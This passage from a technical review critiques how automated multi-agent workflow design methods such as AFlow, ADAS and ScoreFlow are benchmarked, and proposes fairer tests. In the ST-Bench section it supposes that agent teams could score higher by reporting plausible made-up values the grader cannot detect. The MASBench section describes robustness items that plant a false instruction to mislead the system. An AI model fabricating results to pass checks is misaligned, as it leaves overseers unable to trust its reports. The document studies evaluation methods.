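ScoreFlow beat the frozen workflow by 1.2 to 1.4 points on three benchmarks and lost by 0.3 on HumanEval. The frozen workflow was slightly ahead on HotpotQA and MBPP, which Wang and colleagues also tested. Over all six benchmarks, ScoreFlow averaged 89.8% and the frozen workflow 89.4%, so writing a new workflow for every query gained less than half a point.

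Wang and colleagues rely more on coverage. They argue that a few frozen workflows, or even repeated runs of one, already provide most of the benefit of query-level design, because their coverage matches or exceeds ScoreFlow's accuracy. Coverage doesn't reach ScoreFlow's accuracy on every benchmark, however. On GSM8K, ScoreFlow solved more queries with one attempt each than the five best workflows covered together, so even a perfect selector choosing among those five could not have matched it. On both GSM8K and MATH, five runs of the best workflow also covered fewer queries than ScoreFlow solved.

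### What a selector would have to do

Coverage is not an accuracy that a developer can deploy, because a deployed system has to return one answer. If the pool covers a share $c$ of the queries, and the selector picks a correct answer for a share $s$ of those, the system's accuracy is

$$a = c \cdot s.$$

On MATH, $c$ is 87.0%. Picking one of the five workflows at random gives 79.8%, which corresponds to $s$ = 91.7%. The selector needs $s$ = 95.3% to match the best single workflow and 96.9% to match ScoreFlow. A selector that is right on 94% of the covered queries would reach only 81.8%, so the developer would do better to run the best single workflow on every query.

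A selector can work before or after the workflows run. A router reads the query and picks one workflow, so only that one has to run. But it can use only consistent differences between workflows, and can't predict which run will succeed by chance. Running all five workflows and then choosing among their answers costs about five times as much. The choice is easy for code that comes with tests. Without tests, a majority vote misses the correct answer when only one of the five workflows finds it, although such queries count towards coverage.

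A language model can judge the answers instead, but the order in which it reads them may affect its choice. In *Designing Agentic AI Workflow Portfolios under Imperfect Selection and Compute Cost* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sees the candidates in up to six different orders, and the system returns the one it picks most often. This requires as many as six extra model calls per query. The study's pool includes four frozen ADAS programs, three of which take a vote among independent calls. Such similar programs will probably succeed on many of the same queries, so selecting among them would improve results little.

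### A search that hardly tests its candidates

Wang and colleagues also noticed that AFlow spends most of its tokens on testing workflows whose scores barely differ. Their own method, SCALE, replaces most of the testing with predictions:

1. It runs a few ordinary AFlow rounds, with every workflow tested on the full validation set.
2. For each later workflow, the model that writes the workflows (Qwen3-8B) also predicts its accuracy. It reads the code, the prompts, a few sample queries and the results of earlier workflows, including how far off its own predictions were.
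3. The system runs the workflow on only 1% to 3% of the validation set, with a mix of easy and hard queries.
4. It combines the two scores and continues the search as AFlow would.

If $S_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction and $S_{\text{few}}$ is the measured score, the combined score is

$$\hat{S} = (1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,S_{\text{few}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is zero if the two scores differ by no more than a tolerance $\tau$. Otherwise it is $\frac{|S_{\text{pred}} - S_{\text{few}}|}{\tau}\,\psi$, up to a fixed maximum, where $\psi$ is the share of the validation set that the system ran. Suppose the prediction is 0.85, the measured score is 0.60 and $\psi$ is 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.01, $\alpha$ is 0.75 and the combined score is about 0.66. If the tolerance is 0.1 instead, $\alpha$ is 0.075 and the combined score is about 0.83.

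Across AFlow's candidate workflows, the model's predictions had almost no correlation with the full validation scores (0.05). The scores from the few test runs correlated at 0.68 and the combined scores at 0.52, so the ability to rank workflows came almost entirely from running them.

SCALE's final workflows scored 0.6 points below AFlow's on average, and its searches used about 30 million tokens over the six benchmarks, compared with 96 million for AFlow. Three percent of the MATH validation set is only three or four problems. If a search can test its candidates on so few problems and still find workflows that score almost as well, many of the workflows must be about equally good.

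Each of these benchmarks contains one kind of problem, so the experiment doesn't show how much the best structure changes between kinds of task.

### How much the task matters

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five hand-made architectures on six benchmarks that require tools and many steps:

- A single agent works alone in one loop.
- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or counting votes.
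- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents read one another's work and debate it.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets agents message one another directly.

The teams usually had three working agents. Kim and colleagues ran them with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture. The table shows average success rates in percent for five of the benchmarks.

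| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, the single agent scored 34%, the independent agents 35% and the centralised team 28%.

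These differences are far larger than the gap between ScoreFlow and a frozen workflow. Kim and colleagues explain the two extremes by whether the work divides into parts. For a financial question, one agent can read the news while another reads the company's filings and a third examines its operations. To make an item in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and then crafts the item. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, which wasted effort.

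The independent agents are a poor substitute for a majority vote, because that architecture never compares their answers. The budgets also seem to have been unequal, although Kim and colleagues describe them as matched. The centralised team succeeded about as often as the single agent overall, but had only a third as many successes per token, so it probably used about three times as many tokens. The extra computation may therefore explain some of the gain on Finance Agent, but it can't explain the losses on PlanCraft.

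### Predicting the best architecture

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation with 20 coefficients to these results. Its main inputs are the model's general ability, the number of agents and tools, the single agent's score on the task, and measurements of each architecture, such as how many extra turns it takes. The equation correctly predicted the best architecture in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a version that used only the model's ability.

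The training data included other results from the same benchmarks as the held-out configurations, so those configurations were not new tasks. The number of tools also differs for each benchmark, so including it in the equation indirectly identifies the benchmark. When Kim and colleagues held out a whole benchmark, the equation predicted its success rates poorly.

The equation also failed on newer models. Kim and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, and every time it predicted that the hybrid team would do best. That team scored 39% to 44%, while the best architecture for each model scored 48% to 50%. Always using the centralised team would have come within 2 percentage points of the best on average.

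Kim and colleagues draw three more general conclusions, and the evidence for each is weaker than they suggest.

**Little gain above 45%.** Adding agents supposedly stops helping once a single agent gets about 45% right. In the equation, the effect of more agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. This is zero at $P = 0.17$, which Kim and colleagues convert to 45%. But the confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be well above or below 45%. On average, the decentralised team still gained 3 points on Workbench, where the single agent scored 63%.

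Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding because the term for the single agent's score passed a stricter test that allows for having only six benchmarks ($p$ = 0.004). But that term's effect only means that all architectures do better on easier tasks. The term for diminishing gains, which combines the single agent's score with the number of agents, did not pass ($p$ = 0.105). In a separate check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the 45% threshold fitted 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs, though each score came from only 20 tasks.

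Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination overhead does the most harm when a task involves many tools, but the coefficient they cite suggests the opposite. The coefficient on efficiency multiplied by the number of tools is negative, so with many tools the equation predicts lower scores for efficient architectures, and the single agent is the most efficient. The coefficient also fails the stricter test ($p$ = 0.205). The averages don't support the conclusion either. The decentralised team scored highest on Workbench, which has the most tools (16), while every team did much worse than the single agent on PlanCraft, which has four.

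An analysis of the agents' logs puts error amplification at 17.2 for independent agents, which have no central checking, and 4.4 for centralised teams, compared with 1 for a single agent. These numbers estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks fail. Independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as often as the single agent, and centralised teams failed about as often as the single agent. Central checking plausibly catches mistakes, but the amplification figures greatly overstate its effect on the final result.

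### Rules from 28,568 workflows

*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* looks for design rules that apply across tasks. The researchers kept both the intermediate and the winning workflows from their AFlow searches, which gave them 28,568 working programs for 26 kinds of logic puzzle, such as Sudoku and mazes. The programs used GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, with no tools and at most 20 model calls per puzzle.

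A language model then proposed features of the code and prompts that might predict a workflow's score. The researchers tested the most promising features on searches they had set aside, using the 13 kinds of puzzle whose scores were predictable enough. Three patterns held up:

- Workflows that began with several agents working separately, followed by one that combined their answers, scored 4.5 points lower in the median puzzle.
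- Workflows in which agents took turns adding to a shared document scored 13.5 points higher than workflows without one.
- Workflows with longer prompts scored 11.8 points higher than those with shorter ones.

These effects rarely changed direction from one puzzle to another. In the test searches, the shared document helped on nine of the ten puzzles with enough data, though the gain ranged from 1 to 29 points. This favours a common structure over one tailored to each puzzle. But the test searches reused the puzzles from the earlier searches, including the same 20 examples at each difficulty level, so they do not show whether the rules work on new tasks.

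It is also unclear whether the features caused the gains. Prompts may grow longer as the search improves a workflow, which would make length look helpful. Workflows with a shared document cost twice as much to run as those without. The paper's summary presents the 13.5 points as a lead over debate, but those two kinds of workflow averaged 23% and 18%, a difference of 5 points. Workflows that started with separate agents may have done badly because the sampling temperature was 0, which left little variety to combine.

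#### The comparison with a stronger model

The paper also reports that workflows using only smaller versions of GPT-5.4 were more accurate than GPT-5.4 working alone. Accuracy rose from 10% to 89% on navigation puzzles, from 3% to 36% on magic squares and from 47% to 85% on a puzzle about stacks.

GPT-5.4 answered each puzzle only once, so some of the gain may come from extra model calls. The higher figures also can't be averages over all the workflows, because another table in the paper gives those averages as 56%, 13% and 51%. A single answer from GPT-5.4 beat the average workflow on 17 of the 26 puzzles.

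The gain on navigation puzzles is still striking. All three models scored between 8% and 15% on them alone, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini. This may be because the one-shot prompt didn't make the required answer format clear.

### One design per type of task or one per case

*MetaAgent* reports that making one design per type of task uses fewer tokens than making one per case. Its designer model lists the agents, the stages a job can pass through and the conditions for moving between stages. While the system runs, a language model checks these conditions after each step and can send the work back to an earlier stage. The table compares MetaAgent's token use with that of AutoAgents, which makes a new design for each case.

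| Tokens | MetaAgent | AutoAgents |
|---|---|---|
| Six software tasks: design | 5,378 | 19,832 |
| Six software tasks: running | 42,374 | 32,448 |
| Five machine-learning tasks: design | 6,226 | 21,615 |
| Five machine-learning tasks: running | 39,663 | 40,970 |

At these rates, MetaAgent becomes cheaper overall from the fourth software task and the second machine-learning task. Over a very large number of tasks, it would save about 19% on software and 37% on machine learning.

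AutoAgents and MetaAgent differ in much more than how often they design a system. AutoAgents scored zero on every machine-learning task and passed 20% of the software checks, compared with 85% for MetaAgent. A fairer test would compare running MetaAgent's designer once per type of task with running it once per case.

MetaAgent's results also show that a frozen design can adapt to a case while it runs. When the system could not return to an earlier stage, its score on the software checks fell from 85% to 35%, because a tester that found a bug could no longer send the code back to the programmer.

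### A few designs and a rule for choosing

A small set of designs seems to be enough for the tasks in these studies. Of Kim and colleagues' architectures, the decentralised team has the highest average score across the five benchmarks in their table, at 48.9%. Picking the best architecture for each benchmark would raise the average to 54.6%. Using a single agent for PlanCraft and SWE-bench Verified and a decentralised team for the other three would give 54.2%, so two designs are enough for nearly all of that gain. These figures are slightly optimistic because the best designs were chosen after the scores were known.

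Other systems choose from a limited set of designs. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses nine workflows, ranging from a single call to an orchestrator with several workers. *RA-MoWE* (2026) first runs a few reference workflows on training queries. It then groups the queries by how those workflows perform on them and gives each group a specialised workflow. For a new query, it chooses a workflow from the query's text alone.

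On 300 queries from maths, science and programming, *RA-MoWE* scored 4 points higher than a system that chose among the reference workflows, and made 28% fewer model calls. Specialised designs therefore beat general ones here, without a new design for every query. Some of the groups may correspond to the subjects, which would make this close to one design per task.

Kim and colleagues' equation for choosing an architecture picked the wrong one for all three new models, so a developer should test the candidates on each kind of task rather than rely on it. Most of the possible loss comes from a few large mismatches between architecture and task. Choosing wrongly between the single agent and the decentralised team lowers the score by 26 points on Finance Agent and 24 on PlanCraft, but by less than 4 on each of the other three benchmarks. About 50 labelled examples would usually be enough to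 reveal a difference of 25 points.

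## What the benchmarks can and cannot show

Nearly all the evidence that ADAS, AFlow and AgentSquare work comes from 16 public benchmarks. The table lists them by method, with DROP appearing twice. AFlow's validation counts include the problems it later filters out because their scores hardly vary.

| Method | Benchmark | Kind of problem | Validation / test problems | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
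| AFlow | HumanEval | Complete a Python function | 33 / 131 | Queries |
| AFlow | MBPP | Write a short Python function | 86 / 341 | Queries |
| AFlow | GSM8K | School maths | 264 / 1,055 | Queries |
| AFlow | MATH | Competition maths | about 123 / 494 | Queries |
| AFlow | HotpotQA | Combine facts from several passages | 200 / 800 | Queries |
| AFlow | DROP | Read a passage, then count or calculate | 200 / 800 | Queries |
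| ADAS | ARC | Work out the rule behind a grid puzzle | 20 / 60 | Queries |
| ADAS | DROP | As above | 128 / 800 | Queries |
| ADAS | MGSM | School maths in several languages | 128 / 800 | Queries, with some overlap |
| ADAS | MMLU | Multiple choice in many subjects | 128 / 800 | Queries |
| ADAS | GPQA | Graduate-level science | 32 / 166 | Queries |
| AgentSquare | WebShop | Find and buy a product online | No separate test set described | Possibly nothing |
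| AgentSquare | ALFWorld | Household chores in a text simulation | Same | Possibly nothing |
| AgentSquare | ScienceWorld | Simple experiments in a text simulation | Same | Possibly nothing |
| AgentSquare | M3ToolEval | Jobs that need several tools | Same | Possibly nothing |
| AgentSquare | TravelPlanner | Plan a trip within set limits | Same | Possibly nothing |
| AgentSquare | PDDL | Strategy games | Same | Possibly nothing |

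None of these main tests involves an unseen task. In separate, smaller experiments, Hu and colleagues tested their finished designs on other benchmarks and with other models, and Zhang and colleagues tested theirs with other models.

### What a random split measures

AFlow randomly splits its problems 1:4 between a validation set, used for the search, and a test set. Both sets therefore contain the same kinds of problem in about the same proportions, with the same answer format and grader. The test score can show that a design did well on the validation set by luck, but not whether the design would suit a different task.

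Sometimes even the queries aren't all new. According to *MetaAgent-X* (2026), ADAS's code shuffles all the MGSM examples, searches on 128 of them and tests on the next 800. But MGSM has only 250 different problems, each in 11 languages. The chance that a given test question has a translation in the validation set is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{128}{2750}\right)^{10} \approx 38\%.$$

More than a third of the test problems were also used to choose the design. This overlap is a flaw, though probably a small one, because ADAS's meta-agent works from scores and doesn't read the questions a design got wrong.

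To test an unseen task, researchers have to leave out a whole benchmark, as Du and colleagues did for SWIFT.

### Scores near the ceiling

Several of these benchmarks have become too easy. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, one call to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 89.8% of GSM8K. AFlow's best HumanEval workflow scored 99.2% with Qwen-Plus in the comparison by Wang and colleagues.

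Suppose a single call to a current model solves 127 of AFlow's 131 HumanEval test problems. A perfect design would solve four more. If two equally good systems differed on four problems, the probability that one solved all four and the other none would be $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 12.5\%$. Even a perfect design's gain on this test would therefore not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

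Small gains are also hard to separate from ordinary variation between runs. *Rethinking the Evaluation* repeated its runs on 500 MMLU questions and found that accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.1 points, about the size of most of the gains it examined.

Current models may also have seen the problems in training, since AFlow's six benchmarks all date from 2018 to 2021. If a model has memorised an answer, it needs only one call to give it, and the test understates what a design could add on fresh problems. But a meta-agent that recognises a benchmark may write instructions that suit that benchmark unusually well. The size of either effect is hard to estimate because few developers publish their training data.

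### Problems with nothing to divide

*MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) examined 50 tasks from each of three harder benchmarks that researchers often use to test agent teams, to see whether each task had separate branches, meaning stretches of sustained work towards different goals. In GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, 98% of the tasks were a single piece of work or mostly a sequence of steps. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 the share was 74%, and only 11 of the 50 tasks clearly had branches that depended on one another. A typical GSM8K problem has even less work to divide among agents.

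On such tasks, a high score may mean only that the organisation did no harm. *Rethinking the Evaluation* tests this by comparing five learned methods for removing agents or connections from a team, including GPTSwarm, with random removal of the same amount. The tests used six-agent teams on four tasks, with five starting topologies. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.77 points with the learned methods and 0.44 with random removal. In one GPTSwarm run it fell by 86 points, and without that run the learned methods would have been about half a point ahead of random removal. Either way, the choice of which parts to remove made little difference to average accuracy. The models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters), so larger ones may behave differently.

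On LiveCodeBench, which has more recent programming problems, a single agent and an unpruned star-shaped team both scored 50.0%. If a pruned team also scores 50% there, this would not show whether the pruning method preserves useful teamwork.

### Unequal budgets and borrowed baselines

The same star-shaped team did beat the single agent by 4.9 points on GSM8K. But it processed up to 11,900 prompt tokens per question, compared with about 70 for the single agent, so the extra computation may explain the gain.

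Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, removed several other differences by rebuilding six multi-agent systems on shared software, BenchAgent, with the same tools, graders, model (GPT-4.1) and limit on steps per agent call. They ran each system three times on 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks. Five of the six scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below a single agent with tools.

EvoAgent was the exception, beating the single agent by about 3 points while using 27% more tokens. It evolves new prompts for every problem and merges up to five answers, so a fairer comparison would have been with a vote among several single-agent answers. About two thirds of its lead came from BBH, a benchmark of hard reasoning puzzles. In a single run on GAIA, EvoAgent scored 36.4% and the single agent 37.6%.

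The software around the model can matter more than the team's structure. Fu and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 inside Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, which created its own team and solved 110 of the 165 GAIA tasks. The best BenchAgent system solved 77. The two systems had different execution limits and batched the tasks differently, so the result doesn't show which feature helped, but it is a good reason not to compare scores across different set-ups.

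#### How closely a rebuilt system matches the original

When researchers rebuild a rival system, their version may perform better or worse than the original. To check for this, Fu and colleagues compared official or published scores for four systems with scores from independent versions on six datasets. Jarvis has a controller that plans a job and assigns its parts, while AutoGen, as used here, alternates between an agent and a critic.

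| System | Average difference, in points | Largest difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Jarvis | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Debate | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| AutoGen | 5.1 | 11.0 |
| EvoAgent | 6.8 | 12.7 |

Over the 24 comparisons, the difference averages 4.4 points, about equal to AFlow's original lead of 4.3 points over CoT-SC. Some scores rose and others fell, so averaging over the datasets cancels much of the error. EvoAgent's average rose by 3.1 points, and the other averages changed by less than 2.

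Some of these differences may come from chance or from the models, which were not always the same. The check also covers versions that ran outside BenchAgent, so it doesn't establish how faithful the versions in the main comparison were.

#### Old designs on new models

A different problem arises when researchers reuse a finished design as a baseline. *MetaAgent-X* describes a small model trained both to design a team for each query and to play its agents. Its AFlow baseline uses the workflows that AFlow's developers released for maths and code, and its ADAS baseline uses the released MGSM design for maths. Both baselines were run with the models being studied, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

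With Qwen3-8B, AFlow averaged 24.1% and ADAS 20.4% on six maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 27.2% for a single agent and 38.3% for the new method. *MetaAgent-X* attributes the low AFlow and ADAS scores to search-based methods failing to generalise across model sizes.

The comparison was uneven. The new method had trained with the same Qwen model used in the test, on problems that included material from two of the six benchmarks. In the original papers, the main AFlow searches used GPT-4o-mini and most ADAS searches used GPT-3.5, and neither used these six benchmarks. The test therefore gives some evidence about reusing old designs, but very little about what a search with Qwen3-8B could find.

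ADAS had no released design for code, so the researchers ran a new search for that half of the test. With Qwen3-8B, the newly searched designs trailed the single agent by 3.2 points on code, while the reused design trailed it by 10.4 points on maths. The larger gap on maths is consistent with reuse doing harm, but the difference in subject could also explain it.

On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, AFlow's released maths workflow scored 40.6% with the 4B model but only 35.3% with the 8B model, even though the 8B model does much better on its own (55.0%, against 33.2% for the 4B model). This looks like a technical mismatch, perhaps because the 8B model gave its answers in a form that the workflow or the grader handled badly.

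### ST-Bench: scientific data analysis

In *ST-Bench*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) moved the comparison to longer and less familiar work. They wrote 100 data-analysis tasks, most based on published studies of rivers, crops and methane from wetlands. One task is to train three kinds of model to predict the flow of ten rivers, then report how accurate and consistent the models are. Each task has about 20 queries that use different slices of the data. Of the 2,067 queries, 1,184 are for training, 391 for validation and 492 for testing.

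The comparison covered AFlow, GPTSwarm, MetaAgent, AutoAgents and W4S. In W4S, a trained meta-agent designs workflows for a stronger model. Each method ran in two versions, one trained separately on each task and one trained on a category of tasks, such as forecasting or clustering. All systems used GPT-5.

The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a system for reporting usable numbers that meet set targets. A single attempt by GPT-5 scored 11.0. Nine of the ten automatic configurations did better, led by GPTSwarm at 32.0, W4S at 29.4 and AFlow at 26.6. GPTSwarm took about 4.5 times as long as the single agent, and W4S took 1.85 times as long.

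These gains are much larger than those on AFlow's six benchmarks, but Cheng and colleagues found that they came mainly from producing usable numbers more often. When teams and the single agent did produce usable numbers, those numbers met a similar share of the targets. Retries might therefore explain much of the gain. If one attempt gave usable numbers on 20% of queries, four independent attempts would do so on $1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%$, nearly three times as many. GPTSwarm's score was also nearly three times the baseline. Real attempts are not independent, since some tasks probably fail every time, but the single agent should have had the chance to retry.

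A more basic weakness is that the grader checks only the reported numbers, not the analysis behind them. It rejects obvious placeholders such as all zeros or −1, but a plausible made-up value could still pass. A team of agents could therefore score higher by always reporting a value, even if its scientific work was no better.

The searches were also very short. For each task, AFlow ran for two rounds, and GPTSwarm tried three graphs and tested each on two validation queries. With so little feedback, the learned structures are unlikely to have been finely tuned to the tasks.

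ST-Bench doesn't test unseen tasks either. Cheng and colleagues describe the category-level designs of GPTSwarm and MetaAgent as generalising to held-out sibling tasks, but each category's training pool includes queries from every task in it, so the held-out data comes from tasks already seen in training. Leaving one task out of each pool would test transfer with the same data.

### One system for a mixed stream of queries

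Real users may send code, maths and reading questions to the same system. *OOPMAS* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this case, with 40 queries of each kind drawn from AFlow's six datasets. The paper's own system, also called OOPMAS, writes a workflow for each query and can add agents when its existing ones lack the right skills. Every method received the same mixed batch and used GPT-5. The table gives the results in percent.

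| Method | Code | Maths | Reading | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| MetaAgent | 50.0 | 80.0 | 80.7 | 70.2 |
| ADAS | 50.0 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 71.5 |
| OOPMAS | 97.5 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 89.6 |

AFlow's zeros show how badly a workflow designed for one kind of query can fail on another. But they may have come from an unusually bad search. In a separate test on the same benchmark, AFlow scored 65.4% with the weaker GPT-5-nano, while OOPMAS scored 51.0%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, AFlow trailed OOPMAS by about 27 points, which again puts it at roughly 65%.

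OOPMAS also had an unfair advantage. It scores each workflow on the query it is meant to answer, then repairs the workflow if the score is too low, for up to five rounds. The published procedure has no separate test queries, so the system can make several graded attempts at the questions that determine its final score. A deployed system could not grade its attempts this way because it would not have the correct answers.

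Cheng and colleagues omit two baselines. One is GPT-5 answering each query directly, which might do very well, since they call this benchmark largely saturated and report that most OOPMAS workflows finish after one agent call. The other is a fixed program that classifies each query and sends it to one of three workflows. They argue that such a system would be a burden to maintain, but do not test it.

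The researchers also made a harder mix of 180 queries from competition maths, programming contests and graduate-level science. OOPMAS scored 90.8% for $271, and ADAS scored 72.3% for $25. AFlow solved none of the programming problems, because its workflow produced single functions, which suited HumanEval, while the contests required complete programs that read their own input.

### Changing the structure of a task under control

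In both of these benchmarks, the subject, difficulty and answer format change together, so it is hard to say which of them caused a failure. Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Orchestra*, introduced MASBench to study the structure of a task separately. They represent each problem as a graph of sub-tasks, with an arrow from one sub-task to another that needs its result, and vary five properties:

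| Property | What increases | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Length of the longest chain of sub-tasks leading to the answer | Final answer |
| Horizon | Number of earlier answers that the system must carry forward | Intermediate and final answers |
| Breadth | Largest number of results that one sub-task needs | Final answer |
| Parallel | Number of independent parts | Several final answers |
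| Robustness | Number of sub-tasks with misleading information | Intermediate and final answers |

Many of the problems are chains of invented quantities. For example, a problem may give the number of backpacks of one kind, define other numbers in terms of it and ask for a total. The test of robustness is a passage that gives a "magic number", followed by a false note that tells the system to use a different one.

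Ke and colleagues expect deep problems to need little coordination, since one agent can follow a chain, and misleading information to need the most. They conclude that whether several agents help depends on the structure of the task, how the grader checks the work, and the ability of both the designer and the agents. In their pilot experiments, teams often helped little, even on hard competition maths. The role of task structure also fits the result of Jwalapuram and colleagues, whose hand-made organisation helped a lot on a synthetic financial task because each investor's calculation was separate.

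Problems with different structures are graded differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. A system that gets each of five required answers right with probability 0.95 gets all five right only 77% of the time. A horizon problem can therefore look harder than a depth problem just because more answers count. Comparing scores within one property is safer than comparing them between two.

Researchers could also use controlled problems to measure the mismatch between tasks directly. They could search for a design on problems with a depth of four, then test it at depths of six, eight and ten, or on problems that are broad instead of deep. They could then plot the drop in performance against a known change in structure, which isn't possible when moving from GSM8K to HotpotQA. However, results on invented arithmetic problems may not carry over to office work.

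MAC-Bench has more realistic tasks but less of this control. Chen and colleagues took patterns of dependent work from existing benchmarks and recombined them into 48 test tasks in business and software engineering. The branches of a task depend on one another's results or change the same files, and a program checks both partial progress and full completion.

With GPT-6 Luna, a single agent made 17.7% progress on average. Meta-Team, a multi-agent system, reached 22.6%, but three other multi-agent systems reached 5.4% to 9.7%. The order was similar with DeepSeek-Flash, where the single agent made 21.9% progress and Meta-Team 23.9%. No system completed more than three of the 48 tasks. So a team doesn't automatically do better than one agent on tasks that require coordination, and a badly organised team can do much worse. Chen and colleagues did not test AFlow or ADAS, so it is unknown how a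 design found by automated search would do on these tasks.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test of a frozen design on a new kind of task should exclude whole tasks from the design search, including their training and validation queries. Some of these excluded tasks should resemble the ones used in the search, and others should not. On each excluded task, researchers would compare the frozen design with one searched on that task and with the best hand-made design. They need all three scores to calculate how much of the searched design's gain over the hand-made one the frozen design keeps.

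The number of tasks matters more than the number of queries. Let $K$ be the number of new tasks, $n$ the number of queries in each, $s$ the standard deviation of the true gain from task to task, and $d$ the share of queries that only one of the two systems gets right. When the average gain is small, its standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{K} + \frac{d}{Kn}}.$$

With $s$ = 5 points and $d$ = 20%, five tasks of 400 queries each give a standard error of 2.4 points. Twenty tasks of 100 queries each reduce it to 1.5 points with the same total of 2,000 queries.

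The single agent should have the same tools, the same chances to retry and the same budget, including a share of the search cost. If the search costs $C_0$, the design costs $c_d$ per query and the developer expects $N$ queries, the single agent can afford

$$k = \frac{c_d + C_0/N}{c_1}$$

attempts per query, where $c_1$ is the cost of one attempt. With AFlow's costs on MATH ($22.50 for the search and 0.34 cents per query) and 0.05 cents per attempt, the single agent gets 51 attempts when the developer expects 1,000 queries, but only six when the developer expects a million. Researchers should therefore report results for more than one volume. Where a program can't count votes, the single agent also needs the same tests or the same judge as the team for choosing among its attempts.

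Researchers would also have to repeat each search from the start, with a new validation sample and a new random seed. AFlow's scores of 30% and about 65% on the same mixed benchmark suggest that the result can depend heavily on luck in the search. El and colleagues repeated their searches, but tested the designs only on the tasks used in those searches.

Finally, all systems should use the same current model, on tasks where a single agent scores well above zero and well below 100%. Using a current model makes the experiment expensive. Five searches on each of ten tasks would cost about $1,125 at AFlow's price with GPT-4o-mini, but about $28,000 with GPT-5. The GPT-5 estimate assumes about $560 per search, which is what Jwalapuram and colleagues spent per benchmark on AFlow, including the test.
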